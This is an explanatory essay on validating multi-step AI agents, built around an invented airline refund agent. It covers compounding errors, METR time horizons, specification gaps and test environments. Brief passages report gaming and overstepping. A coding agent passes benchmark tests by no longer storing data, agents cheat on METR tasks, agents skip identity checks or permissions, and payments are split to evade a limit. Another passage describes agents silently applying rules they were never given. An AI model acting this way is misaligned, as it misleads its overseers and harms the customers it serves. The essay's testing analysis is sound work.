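# Why multi-step AI agents are harder to build and validate than single models, and the skills the work requires

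## What changes when a model acts in many steps

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result, until it stops or someone stops it. Companies now run agents that repair software, operate websites and answer customers, sometimes with the power to change an order or send money. In a single-model system, one model turns an input into an output that a person or a fixed program then uses. Examples are a spam filter and a model that drafts letters for a clerk to read. People need evidence that either kind of system works before they rely on it. Most methods for gathering that evidence come from testing single models and ordinary software, and they work well for some aspects of agents but badly for others.

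### Validating a single model

A team collects examples of the task, each with an accepted answer, and keeps some out of training as a held-out test set. After training, the team runs the model once on each test input, compares the output with the accepted answer, and divides the number of mistakes by the number of test examples to get the error rate. Suppose an airline's model labels emails "refundable" or "not refundable" and mislabels 40 of 1,000 test emails (illustrative numbers). The error rate is 4%, and allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between about 2.8% and 5.2%, provided the test emails resemble the ones that will arrive. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same structure for language models: a prompt, a response and some grading logic.

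The arithmetic depends on conditions that are easy to overlook because single models usually meet them. Each email has one right label, and that label doesn't affect the next email. A wrong label has no effect until somebody acts on it, so a clerk can still catch it. The output is also the only thing to grade.

### The loop, and the words for its parts

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, divides one pass through the loop into stages. The agent takes in an observation, such as a customer's message, and retrieves relevant information from its memory. The language model then proposes an action. Automatic checks may reject the proposal, for instance because a required field is missing. If they accept it, the action runs and changes both the environment and the memory.

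At step t, the model samples an action a_t from a probability distribution π(a | o_t, m_t), where o_t is the observation and m_t is the retrieved memory. Executing the action changes the environment from E_t to E_{t+1}. Because the model samples its actions, two runs from the same start can diverge. The next observation comes from E_{t+1}, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to the next, and errors accumulate over the run.

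A step is one pass through this loop, consisting of a decision, an action and its result. A tool is a program or service the agent can call, such as a search, a database or a payment system. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and runs the loop. It can be very large. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* that the harness of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has over 196,000 lines of code. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a score for one pairing may not hold for another.

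A trajectory is the full, ordered record of the states, actions, tool results and messages in one run. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, write it as a sequence of triples (s_t, a_t, m_t), where s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, and m_t holds annotations such as a timestamp or the version of a document the agent consulted (Xu uses m differently). Without these annotations, a reviewer often cannot work out why a step happened.

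### A refund that comes out right

An invented airline agent that handles refunds checks the customer's identity, finds the booking, applies the fare rules, computes the refund, pays it and writes to the customer. If the ticket cost 420 euros and the fare rules deduct a cancellation fee of 60, the correct refund is 360. Mistakes are more serious at some steps than at others. Xu separates low-risk, read-only queries from irreversible operations such as payments. The agent can repeat a bad look-up, but the airline may not be able to recover a bad payment.

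In one run, a customer supplies a booking reference and a surname. The agent opens the booking, reads the fare rules, calculates that she is owed 360 euros, pays it and sends a confirmation. It never calls the identity tool. The customer is who she claims to be, so the right person gets the right amount.

This run passes a test that compares the refund with the expected 360. It also passes a stricter test that ignores what the agent told the customer and checks the airline's database for the payment. But the same agent, behaving the same way, would also pay a stranger who copied the reference and surname from someone's printed itinerary. Although the expected answer and the comparison were both correct, the tester learned almost nothing about whether the agent protects customers' money.

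This kind of failure is common. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample refund task whose graders check the refund's final state and require a call to an identity check. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of automated grading, calls this fault "skipped precondition" and gives the example of a refund made without confirming eligibility. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks done on behalf of patients, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those 921 runs they broke at least one procedural rule, and in 164 of the 254 they lacked a necessary permission.

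*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a more alarming figure for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, 48 of the model's 58 runs with a perfect outcome score contained a procedural violation. That number probably overstates the harm, because one very common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the protocol but did not necessarily hurt anyone.

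Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which checks that it is fit for its intended use in its real setting. If the airline's specification requires an identity check before any payment, the run above fails verification, though only a tester who reads the trajectory will notice. If the specification's author forgot to include the check, the run passes verification, but the agent is still unfit to handle refunds. For the email classifier, verification and validation are nearly the same, since the labelled test set serves as both the specification and a sample of real use. They differ more for an agent because its specification also has to cover what it does along the way, and people leave requirements out.

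### Five mismatches

Mirto and colleagues argue that classical software testing, at least in its simplified, component-focused form, makes five assumptions that hold less well for agents. They call the resulting gaps the determinacy, decomposition, specification, environment and temporal mismatches.

Determinacy is the assumption that repeating a test gives the same result, or a predictably equivalent one. When the refund agent is asked about the same booking twice, it reads the fare rules right after opening the booking in one run, but first asks the customer which of two flights she means in the other. Both runs are fine, but a test that requires one exact sequence will fail one of them. The tester therefore has to describe a range of acceptable runs that is narrow enough to exclude the run without an identity check.

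Decomposition concerns whether parts that work separately also work together. Suppose the booking tool reports fares in the currency of purchase and the payment tool expects euros. Each tool passes its own tests, but the agent reads a fare in US dollars, computes a refund of 360 dollars and pays 360 euros. Integration tests are meant to catch such errors, but they cover only the interactions somebody listed beforehand, and the agent decides at run time which tools to combine.

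Some requirements are hard to write as pairs of inputs and outputs, which is the specification mismatch. *Beyond Component Testing* includes "Escalate appropriately" among its examples. Suppose an airline tells staff to escalate cases of hardship, and a passenger with a non-refundable fare cancels because her father has died. It is unclear how much hardship is enough to escalate. Testers call the difficulty of deciding what counts as correct the oracle problem, and it can also make a test too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task on τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result than the task's writers had foreseen.

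The environment can also differ between testing and real use. In testing, a stand-in payment service responds at once, but the real service sometimes makes a payment and then times out before confirming it. The agent sees an error, tries again and pays the customer twice.

The temporal mismatch arises because classical testing assumes a team can establish correctness before release. The refund agent keeps notes from past cases, and one note reads "flexible fares: refund in full". In spring the airline adds a fee to those fares. The agent's refunds on flexible fares are now wrong even though nobody has changed the agent, which is a simple case of drift after release.

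These points are arguments with examples, a different kind of evidence from the counts in the same study. Mirto and colleagues did a mapping study, which classifies and counts papers without pooling their results. They screened 4,767 unique records from five databases, plus 49 from other sources, and kept 262 papers first published between January 2019 and March 2026. They assigned each paper one main concern: behaviour (105 papers), safety (61), the interaction of several agents (47), regulation (35) or whether evidence stays valid over time (14).

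The study warns against reading its counts as evidence that the field has mastered behaviour and neglected time. It did not appraise the quality of any paper, so the counts do not show how mature the methods are. A single reviewer did all the screening, and the authors devised the five-part taxonomy of concerns themselves. A second reviewer who sorted the papers independently agreed on 226 of the 262, which suggests that people can apply the categories consistently but does not show that the categories are the right ones.

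The temporal column is thin partly because papers evaluating language-model agents multiplied while work on time held steady. Papers mainly about validity over time made up 7 of the 53 published before 2025 and 7 of the 209 published from 2025 onward. The count also leaves out any paper that deals with time but has another main concern. It seems safer to rely on the study's remark that evidence about whole trajectories from deployed agents remains scarce. The five mismatches are therefore better supported as reasoning than as measured causes of failure.

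### What was hard already

An engineer who has worked on distributed systems, where many computers cooperate over an unreliable network, may find much of this familiar. Programs that run in parallel have always been able to give different results on different runs, and there is a long line of research on testing them. People who build cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery, test in a closed loop, where each command changes the next sensor reading. Fault injection, the practice of breaking a component on purpose to see what follows, is old too. Even the double refund has a standard remedy: each payment request carries a unique key, and the service refuses to pay twice on the same key. (This works for the refund agent as long as the harness reuses the key on a retry. If the model makes up a fresh one, the protection is gone.)

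Mirto and colleagues concede most of this. They say that agents largely share the environment mismatch with cyber-physical systems, but they name three properties as new or worse in agents.

One property is the open-ended range of actions, combined with planning that is partly random and depends on what has happened so far. Nobody can list all the acceptable trajectories in advance, so any rule for judging a run will be incomplete. Another is that natural language serves as an interface. The refund agent chooses how to use its payment tool based on an English description. If a colleague changes "amount to refund after fees" to "amount to refund", the code is unchanged and still compiles, but the agent may start refunding the full fare. The remaining property is memory that the agent can alter, which makes its behaviour depend on its history and lets small adaptations accumulate within a single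 deployment.

They connect the determinacy and specification mismatches mainly to open-ended actions and natural-language interfaces, and the temporal mismatch to memory. They do not assign decomposition to any of the three. Software teams have dealt for decades with correct parts that fail in combination, and the currency error above could happen in a program with no model in it. With an agent, however, the combinations are no longer fixed in the code, so an integration test cannot simply run each one.

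### Where classical tests still work

Each classical method still applies, but more narrowly. Mirto and colleagues reserve component tests for the parts whose output depends consistently on their input. The refund calculator is one such part, because 420 less 60 must always give 360, and an ordinary unit test can check that. Contract tests apply at the boundaries between programs, where they can confirm that the payment service rejects a negative amount. Hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace the consequences, works when limited to a particular tool call or a handover between agent and human. Fault injection can target the replies from tools, for example by making the payment service time out to see whether the agent pays twice. Change control extends to versions of the model and of the tool descriptions.

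There is decent evidence that this unglamorous work is worth doing. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* and observed that many agent failures begin as ordinary bugs, such as misreading a tool's argument or failing to save a setting. They found conventional tests in 87.3% of the projects, but only 49.7% had any evaluation, benchmark or adversarial testing of what the agent does over one or more steps. They recorded only whether such tests exist, so these figures are a poor guide to the tests' quality, and companies' private code may differ.

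Xiong and colleagues looked more closely at the quality of the tests in ten large agent projects. They focused on the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the lines that parse a requested tool call and carry it out. The projects' tests ran 44% of those lines on average, but only about 5% in RD-Agent, a research agent, and about 93% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. The average for all of the projects' code was slightly higher, at 49%. The researchers also planted small artificial faults in the code that depends on model output, a technique called mutation testing, and the existing tests caught about a third of them.

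Their test generator, which accounts for the data formats and sequences that harness components expect from each other, found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. It caught 43 of 250 historical bugs, far more than the 2 caught by the best competing generator, but still missed more than 80% of them.

Tools for testing whole runs are less mature. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that PyTest and similar frameworks have no native support for assertions about trajectories, outputs that vary, or side effects on the environment. Programmers can write such checks by hand, as in the Anthropic refund example. The paper calls for infrastructure that would make this routine, including assertions over repeated runs and replay of recorded trajectories.

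Even with better tools, developers would still have to turn assurances about components into a claim about a whole trajectory. Mirto and colleagues argue that none of the classical methods can do this by itself. In the refund run that skipped the identity check, the identity tool may have a flawless test record, but the agent never called it.

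## How errors accumulate across steps

A tester can check an agent's steps one at a time, as one would check a classifier, and end up with a success rate per step. The airline needs a different number: the share of refunds that come out right from start to finish. Suppose each of the refund agent's six steps succeeds 96% of the time, the same accuracy as the email classifier, and a single wrong step spoils the refund. Then only 78% of refunds come out right. (This figure, like all those for the refund agent, is illustrative.)

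### From one step to a whole run

Let p be the probability that a step succeeds when every earlier step has succeeded. If p is the same at every step, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake, the probability of getting through n steps is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = p^n

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent that is 99% accurate per step completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 61% of 50-step tasks. To find the per-step accuracy it needs, a team takes the nth root of its target success rate, where n is the number of steps. A 95% success rate over 50 steps requires 0.95^(1/50), or about 99.9% accuracy per step, so the agent would have to go from one error in a hundred steps to about one in a thousand.

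Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the same equation for length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Success falls to a chosen rate s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With s at 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. They see this as grounds for optimism because a gain that looks trivial on a single-step test can make tasks ten times longer feasible.

Error accumulation also makes single-step tests a poor guide to whole runs. If a tester sees 10 mistakes in 1,000 isolated steps, the true mistake rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, allowing for sampling error. Over 50 steps, that small range becomes a success rate anywhere between 40% and 78%. To show with 95% confidence that the mistake rate is below one in a thousand, the tester would need about 3,000 tests with no mistakes. Those tests would also have to resemble the steps of real runs, which is hard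 to arrange because what the agent sees at step 30 depends on what it did in the previous 29.

### Uneven difficulty

The formula is often quoted as a warning, but correlated errors can make the success rate higher than it predicts. If the same number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer runs, more runs have no mistakes. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) applies the formula to 20 steps at 95% accuracy and gets a 36% success rate. It calls such figures an upper bound in practice because errors are often correlated and can cascade, but that isn't right in general.

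Suppose half of the refund cases are simple, with p = 1, and half are awkward, with p = 0.98. The average p is still 99%, so a test on a random mixture of steps gives the same result as before. But over 50 steps the simple cases always succeed and the awkward ones succeed 36% of the time, so the overall success rate is 68% instead of 61%. Over 200 steps, the overall rate is 51% instead of 13%.

This happens only when difficulty varies between cases. If every case has 25 easy steps and 25 hard ones, the chance of completing all 50 is 0.98^25, or about 60%, almost exactly what the formula gives using the average success rate per step.

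Although the overall rate is better, nearly two-thirds of customers with awkward cases still get a bad refund. If the airline can tell in advance which cases are awkward, it should test them separately and perhaps leave them to a clerk.

### Recovery and retry

Agents can also notice mistakes and fix them. Suppose the refund agent notices 80% of its mistakes and retries the step once. A step now succeeds if the first attempt works, or if it fails, the agent notices, and the retry works:

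0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.998

Over 50 steps, success rises from 61% to about 90%. Nearly all the remaining failures come from mistakes the agent didn't detect, so allowing a second or third retry would barely help. Detecting 91% of mistakes would raise success to 95%.

This calculation overstates how much retries help. An agent that misread the fare rules may well misread them again, and if a retry works only half the time, success over 50 steps is 74%. Some steps can't be retried, such as a payment that has gone to the wrong person. When the payment service paid and then timed out, retrying was itself the mistake. Retries also count toward any limit the deployer has set on steps.

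Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read roughly 60 transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes markedly better than older ones, which tended to repeat the failed action. Agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback. This was a qualitative reading of a small sample, but the finding about feedback seems important for refunds. The payment tool returns an error message if the agent leaves out a required field, but the agent gets no such signal if it applies last year's fare rules.

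### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

So far we have assumed that p stays constant through a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task simple enough that errors could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge.

The researchers gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would give that result, so first-turn accuracy was a misleading guide to how the models would do over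 a longer run.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. One possible reason is that the conversation gets longer, and models perform worse on long inputs. Another is that the model's earlier mistakes, which are now part of its input, make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. To separate the two effects, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen fraction of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

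Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the researchers added more wrong answers to the history. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell when it contained mistakes. Larger scale had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but it had not eliminated self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes when the history already contains some.

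Reasoning before answering did fix the problem. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out intermediate reasoning first, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text plausibly, or that removing earlier reasoning from the history may have made each turn more independent. For models without thinking, deleting the earlier history helped, but asking the model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

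Many current agents reason before they act, so the results for models without thinking may have little bearing on them. The researchers present self-conditioning as something they observed in current models and that training might change. They also report finding it on more realistic agent benchmarks, including WebShop, a simulated online store. Still, adding up numbers leaves out most of what goes wrong in real work.

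Self-conditioning lowers the success rate only when an agent can recover from mistakes, because p^n already counts a run as failed after its first mistake. Suppose the refund agent's mistake rate triples, from 1% to 3%, after its first mistake, even if it corrected that mistake. With the same 80% chance of noticing each mistake, success over 50 steps drops from 90% to about 86%. A team could reduce this drop by having the harness restart the agent with a summary of only the confirmed facts of the case, though it would have to make sure the summary left nothing out.

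### A half-life for agents

It isn't always clear what counts as a step. One agent may open a booking and read the fare rules in a single action, while another may take five. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people. Its regularly updated web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains the method. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, though for some tasks it estimates the time. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's probability of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, which the agent usually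 finishes faster than a person would.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a very simple rule could explain the shape of these curves. In survival analysis, the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that nothing has failed so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard is about the same for every minute of human work in a task. This is p^n again, with minutes in place of steps. If the 50% horizon is h, the probability of completing a task of length t is

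S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

so h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success: an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's.

The rule also fixes the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord checked the first ratio on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. Later models fit less well. The table applies the rule to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three later models, using METR's figures. Those for GPT-5 are taken from a forum post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

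| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h | 3 h 06 min |

METR measured the first three models on its original set of tasks and Mythos Preview on a larger set. Every 80% horizon is shorter than a constant hazard rate would imply. For Opus 4.5, applying Ord's rule to the 50% horizon gives 80% reliability on tasks of an hour and a half, but METR's curve gives less than half an hour.

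### How much of the gap comes from mixed tasks

The choice of curve alone can't explain Opus 4.5's result. METR takes both horizons from the same fitted curve, a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, whereas Ord's rule gives an exponential curve. But if a single constant hazard had produced the data, METR's type of curve would still put the 80% horizon at roughly a third of the 50% horizon.

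Mixing easy and hard tasks can. Suppose that 40% of tasks are of a kind on which the agent has a half-life of 30 minutes, and that on the other 60% its half-life is 18 hours. The hazard within each task is perfectly constant. Taking all the tasks together, success falls to 80% at about 28 minutes and to 50% at about 4 hours 46 minutes, almost the same as METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks drag the success rate down early, and after that the easy ones hold it up for hours. (I.e. this is the effect of uneven difficulty from the refund cases, seen through a curve.)

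METR's tasks are mixed in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a single hazard rate applied to all of these tasks, GPT-5 would succeed roughly half the time on each one.

Ord had already raised the possibility of mixed difficulty in a footnote, but in February 2026 he dropped the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He relied on new fits of the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is less than 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. That value would put the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 at 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 but still too long. Because of this gap, Ord had expected an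 unusually low k for Opus 4.5, and he was puzzled when the estimate turned out to be ordinary.

The failure rate per step can fall during a task even if the agent isn't becoming any safer, because harder cases tend to fail earlier. In the refund cases, 1% of runs fail at the first step on average. By step 50, most of the surviving runs are simple cases, and the failure rate per step has fallen to about 0.5%, although neither kind of case has become any easier.

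Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point. If a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a curve of METR's type could come entirely from tasks whose hazards are constant but differ from one another. Opus 4.5, with a ratio of 0.09, and Mythos Preview, with a ratio of at most 0.19, are both well inside that limit. The figures in the table put GPT-5 inside it too, with a ratio of 0.18, but Zhao's own fit to the data from the original tasks is steep enough to rule out such a mixture. The same proof also allows for a hazard that rises within each task, so the curve cannot settle how the hazard changes within a task.

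Zhao therefore looked at how often repeated runs of the same task agree, and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models on the original tasks, the results pointed to a rising hazard. On the larger set of tasks, that finding disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. The method also assumes that a long task is a short one that continues for longer, which cannot be tested with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths. Some caution is sensible because the paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and that he checked the results himself.

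Mixed difficulty is therefore enough to explain gaps as large as the one for Opus 4.5, and probably explains a good part of them, but nobody has shown that it explains all of them. Researchers could test whether it does by running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping the task at different points.

### The limits of time horizons

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Because the Mythos Preview figure is a lower bound, its distance from the constant-hazard prediction could be larger than the table shows.

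In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The notice about 16 hours applies to the earlier set of tasks.

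Changing the tasks can move a horizon. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on its larger task set in January, the 50% horizon rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons also depend on how METR scores runs in which the agent cheated.

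In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. The 80% horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both fall near the top of that range. Where the success rate barely changes with task length, a small error in that rate can greatly change the length at which it crosses 80%, so the 27-minute figure is probably much less exact than it looks.

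The larger difficulty for an airline is that METR's tasks are self-contained technical work whose results a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that horizons on real research work are much shorter than METR's chart implies and are growing more slowly. METR also doesn't count a batch of separate jobs as one long task, so a thousand refunds are a thousand short tasks. The n in p^n is the number of steps in one refund, unless something like the agent's memory carries mistakes from one refund to the next.

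Even a short task can be too long for a model if the airline needs 99% of refunds to be right. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a clerk needs ten minutes for a refund. Under a constant hazard, the model's 99% horizon is about 14 minutes, so the refund falls within it. Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a minute. Ord calls these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR does not publish them. METR explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

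## Stating requirements and building a test environment

An airline has to test its own agent on refunds to find out whether it will get 99% of them right, because it can't work this out from METR's chart. To run that test, the airline must decide what counts as a correct refund and build a test environment.

For the email classifier, the labelled test set is both the specification and the test environment. The refund agent needs a specification that covers its steps as well as its results. It also needs an environment with a customer who answers its questions, bookings it can change and a payment service it can call.

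### The database that stopped storing data

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer saved the values. The benchmark generated its values by a predictable rule, so the new program stored only the rule's starting number and recalculated each value when a test read it.

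Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The researchers call this a "requirement gap", a difference between what people want and what they have written down. The tests also used predictable values, unlike those real users supply. The "model gap" is the difference between test conditions and real ones. "Model" here means the testers' picture of the environment, not a language model.

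In their notation, developers revise a program P until an evaluator E accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass

R is the written requirements and M is the model of the environment. Developers care whether P does what people intend (I) in the real world (W), but the formula includes neither I nor W. Even a mathematical proof that P satisfies R under M leaves open the gaps between R and I and between M and W. Tests can also miss a plain violation of R under M, a problem the researchers call the evaluation gap. For a fixed R and M, a proof could close that gap.

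The paper is about software that agents write, but the refund agent is also software that people test against written requirements in an artificial environment. If the airline's specification omits the identity check, that is a requirement gap. If the practice payment service never times out, that is a model gap. If the specification includes the identity check but the test covers only the amount paid, the fault is in the evaluation.

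Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed for a system in an open, changing world. People often recognise a bad result more easily than they can state the rule it breaks, and they revise what they want after seeing the system work. A manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent processes its first four-figure one. Adding detail to a simulated environment never proves that it includes everything important. They make an exception for tightly bounded tasks, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where a tester can try all 65,536 pairs. A tester can come close to this with the refund calculator if the fare rules are fixed, but not with the agent that uses it.

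This is an argument from principle, illustrated with selected incidents, and certification is a demanding standard. The airline only needs the gaps to be small enough for the money at stake. A second agent reviewing the first one's work helps less than one might expect, because it reads the same incomplete specification. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which uses the same two gaps, leaves them to human approval of the specification and to evidence from live use.

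### Whose requirements?

Benthall and Clark (2025) argue in *Validity Is What You Need* that business agents work among several parties with different aims. At the airline, the customer wants the money today and the finance department wants no overpayments. The fraud team wants identity checks that customers find tedious, and the head of support wants fewer cases to reach clerks.

A good benchmark score for the underlying language model doesn't determine how to weigh these aims. The model was not trained on the airline's private circumstances, and its supplier can offer only general assurances. Benthall and Clark conclude that validation has to happen on the finished application, with the people it serves as judges.

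Their design process starts with a list of the parties, their incentives and which party the system is mainly for. The designer turns that party's objectives into measures, then imagines the agent achieving all of them and looks for perverse results. If the airline counts a case as resolved when the customer stops writing, a very effective agent might send long, discouraging replies. The designer also asks how people will respond to the agent. Once customers learn that mentioning a bereavement gets them a human and perhaps a full refund, more of them may mention one. The team builds the agent only after these steps, then observes it in place and asks the parties whether the assumptions were right.

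Benthall and Clark add that a company with well-specified goals may be able to replace the language model with smaller, simpler programs. That seems right for calculating a refund, but less obviously so for understanding a customer's account of what happened. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives reasons for putting effort into validation but doesn't show that this process produces better agents.

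### A specification for the refund agent

A short specification might look like this (the amounts and times are illustrative).

| Part | Rule | Where a tester looks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay what the fare rules give, to the original means of payment, and explain any deduction | Payment record and final message |
| Forbidden action | Paying, or revealing personal details, before the identity tool confirms the customer | Order of tool calls and messages |
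| Forbidden action | Paying again while the result of an earlier payment is unknown | Payment log |
| Limit on authority | The agent pays up to 500 euros; a clerk approves anything above that | Approval record |
| Handover to a person | Bereavement or serious illness, conflicting fare rules, two failed identity checks, or a payment still unconfirmed after ten minutes | Trajectory and the reason for the handover |
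| Stopping | If the surroundings contradict the agent's instructions about where it is running, take no further action and alert staff | Actions after the first sign of conflict |

Most of these rules concern actions that change something. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied such actions on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The actions made up 14–18% of steps, but each extra or missing one cut the odds of success by 55–96%, depending on the model and task type. An extra or missing look-up cut the odds by at most 19%. Part of this difference comes from the grading, because τ-bench checks the final state of a database, which a look-up can't change. The airline still has good reason to write its most careful rules for payments.

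*PolicyGuard* (2026) takes this approach with an airline's policy, giving each tool that changes data its own file of rules. Some rules set hard limits on what the agent may enter. Others require the agent to look something up first, or require that something has happened in the conversation, such as the customer explicitly agreeing after seeing a full summary. Most of the airline requirements depended on the conversation, so a program that inspects only the payment request can't check them.

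The 500-euro limit is easier to enforce, because the payment service can refuse any larger payment that lacks a clerk's approval. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recommends putting such limits outside the model, since an instruction to be careful is "not a security boundary".

Krentsel and colleagues suggest having someone look for ways to satisfy a specification while defeating its purpose. Two are easy to find here. An agent could split a 900-euro refund into two payments of 450 euros and stay within its limit, so the limit should apply to the whole booking. An agent could also hand every case to a clerk without breaking any of the prohibitions, so the specification should allow a handover only for the listed reasons.

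Agents can also apply rules they weren't given. For example, one might silently drop a refund request because it looks like a duplicate, even though the customer had two bookings. Including examples of right and wrong decisions in the requirements helps prevent these mistakes and clarifies vague words such as "serious".

### Tests without a simulated customer

The fastest tests leave out the language model. They check individual tools, such as the refund calculator, and the parser, which turns the model's output into a tool call. If the model writes "1.200,00" in the continental European style, a parser built for English numbers may read it as 1.2, and the customer would be refunded €1.20 instead of €1,200. These tests run in a fraction of a second, so a team can repeat them after every change, but they can't show whether the agent will choose the right tool.

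Testers can save the tools' replies from past cases and run the agent against these recordings. The model makes new decisions on each run, but the booking tool always returns the same booking. If a colleague rewords a tool description or the supplier updates the model, the team can quickly check whether the agent still makes the right payment request in those cases. The team mainly has to pay for the model calls and remove personal data from the recordings.

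Recorded tool replies work only while the agent stays close to the original run. If it looks up a booking that wasn't recorded, the test has no reply to return. After it pays a refund, the recorded booking still shows the refund as owed, so the test can't show what the agent would do next in reality. Recordings also go out of date when the fare rules or the tools change. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that a stand-in tool, as well as returning the right replies, should reproduce how the real tool's description affects the agent's reasoning.

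### A simulated airline

To follow a whole case, the tester needs an environment that changes when the agent acts. It contains invented bookings, the fare rules, working copies of the tools and a customer who answers questions. In τ-bench and τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer by following instructions about what the customer wants. At this layer, a tester can catch errors that arise between steps, such as the mix-up between dollars and euros.

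Building the copies takes a lot of work. The software company StrongDM describes a "Digital Twin Universe" of clones that imitate the behaviour of the outside services its products depend on, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. By its own account, the company runs scenarios against the clones and estimates what fraction of the trajectories would satisfy the user. The results depend on how closely the clones match the real services, since any difference in behaviour leaves a model gap in the test.

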